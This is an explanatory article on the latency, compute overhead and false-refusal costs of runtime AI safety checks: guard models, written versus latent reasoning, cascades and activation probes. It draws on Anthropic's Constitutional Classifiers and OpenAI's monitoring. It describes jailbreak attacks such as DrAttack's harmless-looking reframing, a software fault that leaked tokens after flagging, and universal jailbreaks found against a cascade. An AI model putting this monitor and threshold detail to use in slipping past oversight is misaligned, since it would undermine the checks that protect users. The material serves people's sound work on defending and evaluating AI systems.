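# The latency and compute cost of runtime safety checks, and the pressure to remove them

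## What a runtime safety check does and how its cost is counted

A runtime safety check is a test that runs while a system is in use and can block, stop or report what the system does. Examples in ordinary software include a line of code that halts a program when a number makes no sense and a limit that stops a trading firm from sending a far larger order than it intended. In AI systems, the check is often a second model, called a guard model, that classifies users' requests and the main model's responses. A check takes time or computing power, it blocks some harmless work, and somebody has to build and update it. Users rarely notice a working check but do notice a slow product, so a company that wants its product to be faster or cheaper faces pressure to remove checks.

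### Where a check can sit

When a person asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the operator can check the prompt before the main model reads it. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built such a check for questions about Chinese law and company compliance.

The operator can also check the answer while the main model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that checks the prompt by itself, then checks the answer in batches as it appears, each time together with the prompt. The prompt matters because a user may have told the model to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring", and a check of the answer alone could easily miss that.

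The operator can also check logged conversations afterwards. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that picks out the logged conversations human reviewers should read. By then the user has already received the answer, but the operator can still close an account or fix the earlier checks.

An AI agent acts through software tools as well as writing text, so the operator can also check its actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a flight to Thursday. The agent reads the booking email, searches for seats, cancels the old ticket and pays for a new one. Checks on the prompt and the final reply work as they do for the chatbot, but the agent pays before it gives its final reply, so the operator may want to check each action before the agent carries it out. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard that can inspect every call an agent makes to a tool, about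 four calls per task in the paper's tests. A monitor follows the agent's actions, and its written reasoning where available, over the whole task.

Some checks are blocking, which means the output or action waits until the check has finished. Others are asynchronous, which means they run while the output or action goes ahead and can only stop or report it later.

### Tokens, inference and activations

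A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running a trained model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the process in which an AI "generates outputs based on a given input". The model takes in the prompt's tokens, then produces its answer one token at a time. It must process every token using its parameters, which are numbers set during training.

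This makes the token a convenient unit of measurement, and vendors bill by it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that four large vendors return counts of input tokens, output tokens and, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, reasoning tokens with each request. A guard model's usage is counted in the same units.

As a model processes a token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Normally these are "used, then discarded", as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads them before they are discarded, which takes far less compute than running a second model over the text.

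### Four costs

Latency is the time a user or program waits, including any delay a check adds. When a chatbot shows its answer as it writes, people mostly notice the time to first token, which is the wait between sending the prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. A blocking check on the prompt can add to that wait.

The ride-hailing company Uber has to budget for this. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe blocking checks on what customers ask Uber's agents and on what the agents reply, with a requirement that the guard model answer in under 100 milliseconds. Guard models on other companies' servers could not meet it consistently, so Uber runs an open model on its own machines. The limit also helped to decide which one. A candidate with a median latency of 150 milliseconds let through 7% of a set of generic attacks. The model that Uber deployed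 has a median of 95 milliseconds and let through 15%. (It also blocked fewer harmless requests, at most 1% against up to 4%, so speed was not all it had going for it.)

The second cost is computing power. Engineers usually state it as compute overhead, which is the check's computation as a percentage of the computation used by the system it checks.

Checks also block some harmless requests or actions, and the rates of these false refusals vary enormously. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an early prototype that outsiders were invited to attack refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Chen's model flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal questions, apparently because they contained alarming words, but only one after it was trained on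 such cases. The fastest model that Pal and colleagues tried took 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of the harmless requests.

Engineering effort is the hardest of the four to measure. Whenever developers add a tool to an agent or rewrite its instructions, its permitted tasks change, and someone has to update the guard's rules. Pal and colleagues considered a method that compares each request with stored examples. It had the lowest latency of the four designs they studied, but they rejected it partly because maintaining examples for every agent would become expensive. They instead use written lists of permitted requests, which also need upkeep. On their benchmark, a guard with only a general description of the agent wrongly approved 25% of the messages it should have blocked. Adding a list of permitted requests reduced that to 9.9%, and one round of studying the mistakes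 and rewording the list reduced it to 4.7%, with almost no change in false refusals. Latency and compute figures do not include the hours spent on that rewording.

### Why an average delay misleads

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a check on agent actions that settles most cases with fast tests and sends the doubtful ones to a judge model, which takes 1.2 seconds per call. The judge runs on 3.1% of decisions. An average task has two decisions, so the mean added delay is 0.073 seconds per task.

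Hardly any task has a delay near the average of 0.073 seconds, though. If every task has two decisions and the doubtful ones occur at random, about 94% of tasks wait 0.01 seconds or less, and the other 6% wait at least 1.2 seconds. Tail latency is the delay in these slowest cases. Engineers usually report it as the 99th percentile (P99), the delay that only one case in 100 exceeds. Here the P99 would be about 1.2 seconds, roughly 16 times the average.

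Some checks can also take much longer than average because they may have to run more than once. The guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) can send an agent's plan back for revision and then check the new plan. It added an average of 5.1 seconds per step, and 24.2 seconds in the worst case. The largest delays usually came when the agent had a long context (all the text it had to take into account) and the guard used all its permitted attempts.

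The chance of hitting a slow check also grows with the number of checks in a task. If one check in 100 is slow, a chatbot request with a single check has a 1% chance of hitting a slow one, while an agent task with 20 checks has an 18% chance of hitting at least one.

### The basic compute formula

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

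Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network runs for each token, so N must count only the active parameters. Uber's guard model, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token.

When a guard model processes the same tokens as the main model, the number of tokens cancels out:

compute overhead ≈ (2 × N of guard × tokens) ÷ (2 × N of main model × tokens) = N of guard ÷ N of main model

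Suppose a guard with 4 billion parameters checks a main model with 100 billion, and both use all their parameters for every token. The guard needs 8 billion operations per token and the main model needs 200 billion, so the guard adds 4% to the compute. If the main model used only 10 billion of its parameters per token, the same guard would add 40%.

The formula gives a good first estimate, but it can be badly wrong because the guard often does not process the same tokens. Ovalle and colleagues count 29.9 trillion operations per item for OpenAI's guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and 9.8 trillion for Iris Content Guard, a threefold difference, although the two activate similar numbers of parameters per token (3.6 billion and 3.2 billion). At its high-effort setting, OpenAI's model generates 1,758 tokens on average, which alone takes 2 × 3.6 billion × 1,758, or about 12.7 trillion, operations.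 Iris Content Guard generates no text and only returns scores.

Repeated reading has a similar effect. A main model can usually store its work on the earlier part of a conversation and reuse it. A guard that rereads a record of constant length from the start at each of ten checks does ten times the work of a single check, so the 4% in the example becomes 40%. The check that Cunningham and colleagues describe avoids this because it also stores and reuses its work.

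Long contexts matter because of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for it, so that the full cost per token is

2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (model width)

where the width is the quantity of numbers that the model carries for each token from layer to layer. For a model of the standard proportions they assumed, the attention term divided by 2N comes to the context length divided by 12 times the width. Take a width of 4,096. At 4,000 tokens of context attention adds about 8%, and at roughly 49,000 tokens it doubles the cost. A small guard feels this sooner than a large model does, since it is narrower, and its true overhead on long documents is therefore higher than the ratio of sizes suggests.

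The formula counts operations, so it leaves out idle hardware. A company pays for chips, and a guard has to stay loaded in a chip's memory even when no requests arrive. Chen kept the guard permanently loaded, which made it about twice as fast as starting it cold. In a live test of 130 queries, an ordinary processor resolved 123, and only 7 went on to the specialised chip that held the guard. The memory a guard needs also depends on its total parameters rather than its active ones. Iris Content Guard needs as much computation as a model with 3.2 billion parameters but has to store 28.7 billion.

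### Percentages of what

Published overheads look comparable because they are all percentages. Before comparing two of them, one needs to know what each is a percentage of.

Sharma and colleagues reported an overhead of 23.7%. They took 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot traffic, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced the guard models and the main model at the company's list prices per token. The overhead is therefore a percentage of the main model's inference price on traffic with very long inputs and short answers. The same check could have a different percentage overhead on a different mix of traffic.

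Cunningham and colleagues give 3.5% for a later system, but this is relative to the compute used by an earlier set of checks, so it does not show a fall from 23.7%. Multiplying the two figures would not give a reliable overhead either, because the earlier set used a different guard for outputs and protected a different model from the one behind the 23.7%. Anthropic also estimates the later system's overhead at roughly 1% of a main model's compute, assuming it runs on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. However, the company had tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet takes less compute to run, as its lower price suggests, the same check would be a larger percentage of Sonnet's inference.

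A percentage may measure time rather than computation. *StepGuard* reports that its guard accounts for 7.24% of the time a task takes, or about 2.5 seconds out of 35. An agent may spend most of its task time waiting for tools, so this figure is a poor measure of how much computing power the guard needs.

The overhead percentage changes most when it is measured against all of a company's computing instead of only the inference it monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute is monitored. The monitoring would add 2% to the company's total compute if the monitored work were a tenth of that total, and 10%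 if it were half.

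## Separate models that classify prompts and outputs

A guard model is separate from the main model, so an operator can use the same guard with several main models and replace either one without retraining the other. The delay the guard adds for users depends heavily on how much text it generates before giving a verdict.

### From text to verdict

The operator first has to decide what text the guard receives. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the guard on prompts receives the user's whole input inside a template that describes the task. Other guards, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), also receive a written policy, so a gaming forum can supply its own rule about posts on cheating.

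The guard then returns either a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a guard for prompts that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. A short program first decodes any text that the user has disguised in Base64, a code made mostly of letters and digits. An embedding model with 33 million parameters then turns the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Finally, a small classifier multiplies each of those numbers by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1:

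p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The guard compares p with a threshold, which Ahmed and colleagues set at 0.25. If p reaches the threshold, the user gets a refusal and the main model never receives the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model. At this threshold, the classifier caught 94.7% of harmful prompts in the main test and blocked 5.4% of harmless ones.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but tends to block more harmless prompts. An attack called DrAttack breaks up a harmful request and reassembles it inside an innocent-looking frame, such as a research question. Another of the team's classifiers caught none of 60 such prompts at a threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold blocked none of 2,000 harmless prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their main test, where about 5% of the prompts that the same classifier flagged at 0.25 were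 harmless, since a threshold of 0.03 would have blocked those as well.

To set the thresholds for its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic first limited how much false refusals could increase (by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of longer chatbot conversations, for instance). It then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

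Anthropic published this system in January 2025 as a defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompt wordings that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic had a language model write examples of each kind, then trained two classifiers on them.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and labels it. The output classifier scores, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if any score passes the threshold. The output classifier reuses its computation from earlier tokens and doesn't generate any text.

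With only the main model's own safety training as a defense, about 14% of attacks succeeded in a sample of prompts written by hired attackers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Those figures are for the early prototype, which refused far too many ordinary requests to be usable. The test also exposed a fault in the surrounding software that, for a time, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

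For the improved version, Anthropic built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. According to Anthropic's later summary, the success rate of test jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. This version added 23.7% to compute and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

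*Constitutional Classifiers* also evaluates Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the guard, guided only by a prompt. The variants included prompts with and without worked examples, and written reasoning before the verdict. Each used more compute, refused more harmless conversations and stopped fewer attacks than the small trained guards, whose overhead was nearly a quarter. Anthropic has since moved to the successor that judges prompt and answer together and uses less compute.

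### Why written reasoning is slow

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a label, which takes much longer than reading the same amount of text. A language model has all the tokens of a prompt from the start, so it can process them in one pass. It has to write tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. Reading 300 tokens and writing 300 tokens take about the same number of arithmetic operations, but writing takes 300 passes instead of one, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every pass.

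In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long the guard model GuardReasoner takes with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version wrote about 285 tokens per case and took 792 milliseconds. When the team retrained it to give only its labels, it wrote about 15 tokens and took 68 milliseconds. The other 270 tokens therefore took about 724 milliseconds, or 2.7 milliseconds each.

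A guard model can reduce the delay by giving its label before its explanation. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard from the vendor FutureAGI that does this. The median time to the label was 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images, while the full explanation took about 650 and 740. The operator's software can block or release the content as soon as the label arrives, and log the explanation later. The drawback is that an explanation written after the label cannot improve it.

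### Reasoning without writing it down

Other developers try to keep the reasoning without having the model write it out. A language model normally uses its final activations to choose a token, then starts the next step from that token. In latent reasoning, it skips the token and uses the activations as its next input. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard called CoLaGuard this way in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. They began with a model that wrote out its reasoning, then replaced the text in stages until only six latent steps remained. REALGUARD works similarly but can stop early, and its largest version needed 1.6 steps on average.

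LR-Guard, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), avoids even those few sequential steps. It adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt and processes them in the same pass as the prompt. Eight tokens represent the most innocent reading of the prompt, eight represent the most harmful reading, and sixteen represent the comparison between them. During training, the researchers pushed the model's activations at these tokens towards those of ARBITER, an older guard that writes out both readings and the comparison in full.

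The table compares each guard with the written-reasoning guard it imitates. All the guards have about 8 billion parameters. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the batch size is the number of inputs it processes together.

| Guard | Chip | Batch size | Time per input | Time with written reasoning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALGUARD | not stated | 8 | 56.83 ms | 792 ms | 13.9 times |
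| CoLaGuard | one H100 | not stated | 342 ms | 4,408 ms | 12.9 times |
| LR-Guard | H100 | 1 | 505 ms | 9,821 ms | 19.4 times |
| LR-Guard | H100 | 50 | 61 ms | 664 ms | 10.9 times |

CoLaGuard also generated 22.4 times fewer tokens than GuardReasoner, 12.9 per case against 289.4.

LR-Guard looks slow at batch size 1 because it still writes a short structured answer listing the phrases it flags as unsafe. The verdict alone takes 70 milliseconds and the list takes another 435, so an operator who only needs a yes or no could drop the list and save most of the time.

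Its advantage over ARBITER shrinks at batch size 50 for a related reason. When a chip generates text for one user, it fetches all the parameters to produce a single token and leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. With 50 users, one fetch is enough to produce 50 tokens. Batching therefore helps the guard that generates the most tokens, and a speed-up measured at batch size 1 overstates what a busy operator would save.

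A guard that reasons without words leaves no reasoning for a human reviewer to read, so REALGUARD has a second small model that writes an explanation on request, in about a quarter of a second. Liu and colleagues warn that these explanations can sound convincing and be wrong. In one example, a user asked whether "digoxen" (apparently the heart drug digoxin, which can kill in overdose) is fatal, and the chatbot said it was not. The guard labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation described it as factual.

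### The slow cases

Reflex-Guard's latency has a long tail even though every prompt goes through the same steps. Ahmed and colleagues sent 100 prompts through the version with the simplest classifier, on a Tesla T4, a modest Nvidia chip. The median latency was 40.85 milliseconds, the mean was 53.17 and the 99th percentile was 325.80.

Half of the prompts finished in under 41 milliseconds, a delay that a typical user would not notice. The mean is 12 milliseconds higher, and four or five prompts per 100 that took around 300 milliseconds each would be enough to explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues mention scheduling on the chip and the program's periodic clearing of memory among the overheads, and neither depends on how difficult a prompt is to judge.

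The P99 is eight times the median. In a service with a million requests a day, the guard alone would delay 10,000 of them by at least a third of a second, more than three times the 100 milliseconds that Ahmed and colleagues consider acceptable for real-time use. This estimate is rough because the P99 of 100 measurements depends on the slowest one or two.

The paper's abstract gives 95.9% of harmful prompts caught at 37.6 milliseconds, but omits that the two numbers come from different classifiers. The classifier that caught 95.9% had a median latency of 53 milliseconds and a P99 of 464. The 37.6-millisecond figure is a sum of component times that leaves out the overheads.

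Median latency can hide large differences in the slowest checks. Avinash and colleagues measured a median time to label of 105 milliseconds for audio and 107 for images, but the 99th percentile was 381 milliseconds for audio and only 126 for images. At that percentile, images would fit within a limit of 150 milliseconds and audio would not, which an operator could not tell from the medians alone.

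### What laboratory timings cannot show

The "time per input" in a benchmark is often shorter than the time a user waits. At batch size 50, Islam and colleagues report 61.16 milliseconds per input and 16.35 inputs per second for LR-Guard. Since 1,000 divided by 61.16 is 16.35, the first number must be the time for the whole batch divided by 50. The batch takes about 3.1 seconds, and a user whose prompt is in it may wait that long, compared with half a second at batch size 1. Larger batches reduce the compute time per input but make users wait longer for an answer. If Liu and colleagues calculated their times in the same way, REALGUARD takes about 455 milliseconds to process a batch of eight, and the 57 milliseconds in the table is a better measure of compute use than of delay.

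Queueing also adds latency. Suppose a guard takes exactly 50 milliseconds per prompt and handles one at a time, and prompts arrive at random. At 10 prompts a second, the guard is busy half the time, and standard queueing theory gives an average latency of 75 milliseconds, including the wait for earlier prompts. At 18 prompts a second, the guard is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 275 milliseconds. A benchmark that sends each prompt only after the last one has finished doesn't measure this delay, because no queue forms.

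Benchmarks may also leave out some of the processing. Chen timed a small classifier at 10.5 milliseconds when the program had already prepared the text, and at 38.9 milliseconds when it had to start from the raw prompt. Avinash and colleagues measured a median of 26 milliseconds for Protect on an H100 when they limited its output to two tokens, compared with 65 milliseconds in its normal configuration. They cite Protect's lower maximum delay in the two-token test as an advantage over two rival guards, but its 99th-percentile delay was the highest of the three.

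For these reasons, times from different papers can differ widely. Sai and colleagues timed GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version at 4,408 milliseconds, more than five times the 792 milliseconds that Liu and colleagues measured, although it generated nearly the same number of tokens in both tests. Batch size may account for much of the gap. The speed-ups from the two papers are much closer, at 12.9 and 13.9 times. A ratio measured on one machine is therefore more useful to an operator than a time in milliseconds, but neither replaces a test on the operator's own hardware and traffic.

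### Whether faster guards lose accuracy

Researchers usually score guards by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

Sai and colleagues compared CoLaGuard with Llama Guard 3, a guard from Meta that gives its label without reasoning first. Llama Guard 3 took 111 milliseconds and scored 75.6, while CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds and scored 83.8. The two guards also had different training data, so the test does not show how much of the eight-point difference comes from reasoning.

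Liu and colleagues ran a better controlled test. They further trained copies of GuardReasoner on the same data in different ways. Among the copies with 8 billion parameters, the one that gave only labels scored 83.0, the one that still wrote out its reasoning scored 83.6, and REALGUARD scored 85.0. Among those with 3 billion, the copy that gave only labels scored slightly higher than the one that wrote out its reasoning. Dropping the written reasoning lowered the score by at most 0.7 points at any size. But GuardReasoner had already been trained on written reasoning, so a guard trained only on labels might do worse.

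Written reasoning can even make guards perform worse. Avinash and colleagues trained one set of guards to give only a label and another to write out its reasoning first. The guards that reasoned first scored 2 to 8 points lower at detecting violations in all four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. After reading the outputs, the researchers suspected that the guards were overthinking. The underlying model was small, and a larger one might benefit more from the extra text.

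The results are less reassuring for prompts written to fool a guard. On a set of about 3,100 of these, GuardReasoner scored 93.6 at 8 billion parameters, REALGUARD 92.6 and CoLaGuard 88.2. At 1 billion, REALGUARD was almost 3 points behind GuardReasoner. It was ahead only at 3 billion, the size Liu and colleagues emphasise, and by less than a tenth of a point. LR-Guard, however, slightly outscored its slow teacher on a set of jailbreaks. Faster guards can stay accurate on such prompts, but an average over ordinary benchmarks does not show which ones do.

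Using a smaller guard model reduces protection more predictably. When Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false refusals.

F1 can also hide the tradeoff that matters most to an operator, between catching harmful requests and wrongly flagging harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a fast guard model, scores 83.7 on harmful requests when the tester reads its labels loosely and 76.5 when the tester reads them strictly. But the strict reading catches 95% of harmful requests, while the loose reading catches only 78%, so an operator worried about chemical weapons might well prefer the strict reading despite its lower F1.

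### What OpenAI pays for reasoning

OpenAI's October 2025 post acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the version with 120 billion parameters scores no higher than the one with 20 billion on the company's own moderation test, with both at 82.9.

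The main advantage of a guard that reasons from a written policy is that it can apply a new policy as soon as somebody has written it. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from examples, so each policy change means collecting new examples and training again. OpenAI uses an internal reasoning guard, Safety Reasoner, when it launches products. The company often starts with strict rules and a large amount of compute, then adjusts the rules as it learns what users do.

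OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, but its post does not define the total. If the total consists of the safety reasoning plus the work it checks, a 16% share is an overhead of 16 ÷ 84, or about 19%. This is a peak for certain launches, so it is a poor guide to the usual level. To limit the compute used in fields such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates.

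## Cutting the cost with two-stage checks and activation probes

OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner evaluates. This is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a check that uses more. Most traffic is easy to recognise as harmless, so the second check runs on only a small share of it. The compute saved depends on how much the first check uses and on the escalation rate, the share of traffic passed to the second check.

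### The cascade formula

Suppose an operator has N requests to check. The first stage costs c1 per request and reads all of them. It escalates a share p, and the second stage costs c2 for each of those. The total is N × c1 + p × N × c2, so the average cost per request is

C = c1 + p × c2

Without the first stage, every request would use c2 of compute, so the cascade saves compute as long as p stays below 1 − c1 ÷ c2. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, the operator can escalate up to two-thirds of requests before the cascade uses more compute than the second stage alone. Even if nothing needed escalating, every request would still use c1, so this first stage can cut compute by at most a factor of three.

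A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can raise far more of them than an ordinary guard could. It must miss few attacks, though, because the second stage doesn't check what the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. Operators therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept a higher p.

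### Anthropic's exchange classifier and first cascade

Anthropic turned to a cascade after a new classifier raised compute by 50%. This exchange classifier, which reads each part of an answer together with the prompt, replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers. Outside testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. Compute rose because the exchange classifier was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the old answer classifier was a small model.

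For the cascade, Anthropic built the second stage from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage was an internal model about a third of the size and cost, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives

C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of this cost, which is the share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. The figures match so closely that Anthropic may have calculated the 77% from the same rounded numbers, in which case the match is only a weak check.

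The formula is less accurate for the total saving. It predicts that the cascade uses 0.433 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, a 2.3-fold reduction. The updated second-stage classifier also used a third of the compute of the original exchange classifier, so the total reduction should be about 6.9-fold. The paper reports a 5.4-fold reduction, which means the cascade used about 28% more compute than the formula predicts. The paper does not explain the gap. Rounding could account for most of it, since a 2.5-fold reduction from the new classifier and an escalation rate of 12% would give 5.5. Escalated conversations may also be longer than average, which the formula would miss because p counts conversations while compute depends on tokens.

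The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so escalating less would have helped only a little. Halving p to 5% would cut C by 12%, from 0.433 to 0.383. A large saving required a much cheaper first stage, and Anthropic built one that reads activations the main model has already computed.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is the simplest kind of activation probe. At each token t, it takes the list of activations ψ, multiplies each one by a weight it learned in training, and adds up the results and a constant b:

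z_t = w · ψ_t + b

It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1, as Reflex-Guard does, but needs no separate embedding model to supply the numbers. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the main model. Versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one alarming word in a chemistry student's question could set off the probe. During training, Anthropic therefore averaged z over the latest 16 tokens:

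average z_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

In use, the probe replaces this with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new value with the previous average in a fixed proportion α:

EMA_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × EMA_(t−1)

Old tokens gradually lose influence, and the software has to remember only one number between tokens instead of 16.

Training was also difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. A dangerous answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and if training treated that paragraph as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Anthropic therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to e raised to the power of the averaged z, so tokens with low scores have little effect. The probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily penalized for a confident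 alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. This suits a check in which a single alarm stops the rest of the answer. In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the cascade formula, c1 is therefore negligible, and C is approximately p × c2.

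A count of operations leaves out the time needed to copy activations to where the probe can read them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured this delay for an agent running on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation.

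In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) timed the calculation itself with an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. A probe made of a small neural network took about 160 microseconds per activation. Eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of the time the model took to generate it. The model was GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, running on a laptop processor. A data-centre chip generates tokens much faster, so the same probes could take up a larger share of the time, but Khatri has not yet measured this. The delay also depends on the software that serves the model. The popular program vLLM processes many users' requests in one batch, so waiting for one user's probe delays the whole batch.

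### Four systems compared

Anthropic's final design, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls production-grade, runs a linear probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two:

final z = 0.55 × z of probe + 0.45 × z of classifier

Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and classifier together stopped substantially more attacks than two language-model classifiers did, even though the two classifiers cost more to run.

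The table compares the design with the three before it. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
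| Last generation (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade (probe, then classifier) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the production-grade system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where the system judges real traffic but its verdicts don't normally take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would therefore have caused about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only what the complete system flagged.

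The cascade formula closely matches the drop in compute from 27.8 to 3.5. Both systems have a second stage built from Claude Haiku 4.5, so C falls from 0.433 × c2 to about 0.055 × c2, a 7.9-fold reduction, and the paper reports roughly eight. For a similar pair tested on its set of dangerous exchanges, the paper also reports a 100-fold saving compared with running the classifier on everything. Against the same baseline, an escalation rate of 5.5% gives a saving of about 18-fold, which is a better guide to what an operator would get from real traffic.

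Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production-grade system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This supports Anthropic's view that the system still protects against attacks with less compute, but it is weak evidence that protection improved. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would still find at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it had the last generation's rate of serious vulnerabilities, that would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the payments to testers and four of the eight questions before it tested the two cascades, which makes the rates harder to compare.

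Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak isn't conclusive either. In the bounty programme, they found no attack on the two-stage cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Which baseline the savings use

The production-grade system refuses 0.05% of traffic, which is less than the last generation but more than the two systems in between. This is a 32% drop from the last generation's 0.073% in the table. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which gives a drop of 87%.

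The two older figures come from different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals from the original classifiers. The "last generation" in the table is a later re-implementation with its own thresholds, and the 0.073% was measured during its first week on production traffic. If the figures are comparable at all, more than nine-tenths of the improvement came before Anthropic added exchange classifiers or probes.

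Multiplying the 3.5% in the table by the original guards' 23.7% gives 0.83%, close to Anthropic's estimate that the system adds "roughly 1%" to compute. The two percentages have different baselines, so this shows only that the published numbers are roughly consistent.

### Anthropic's earlier study of cheap monitors

Anthropic compared several ways to reuse the main model's computation before it built these cascades. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested probes and separate classifiers on prompts about biological weapons. They couldn't publish the models' architecture for commercial reasons, so some of the costs below are illustrative.

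| Check | Assumed cost (% of main model) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between the separate classifiers at 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on an added question about harm | 3 | About the same as the probe above |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | About the same as the separate classifier at 25% |

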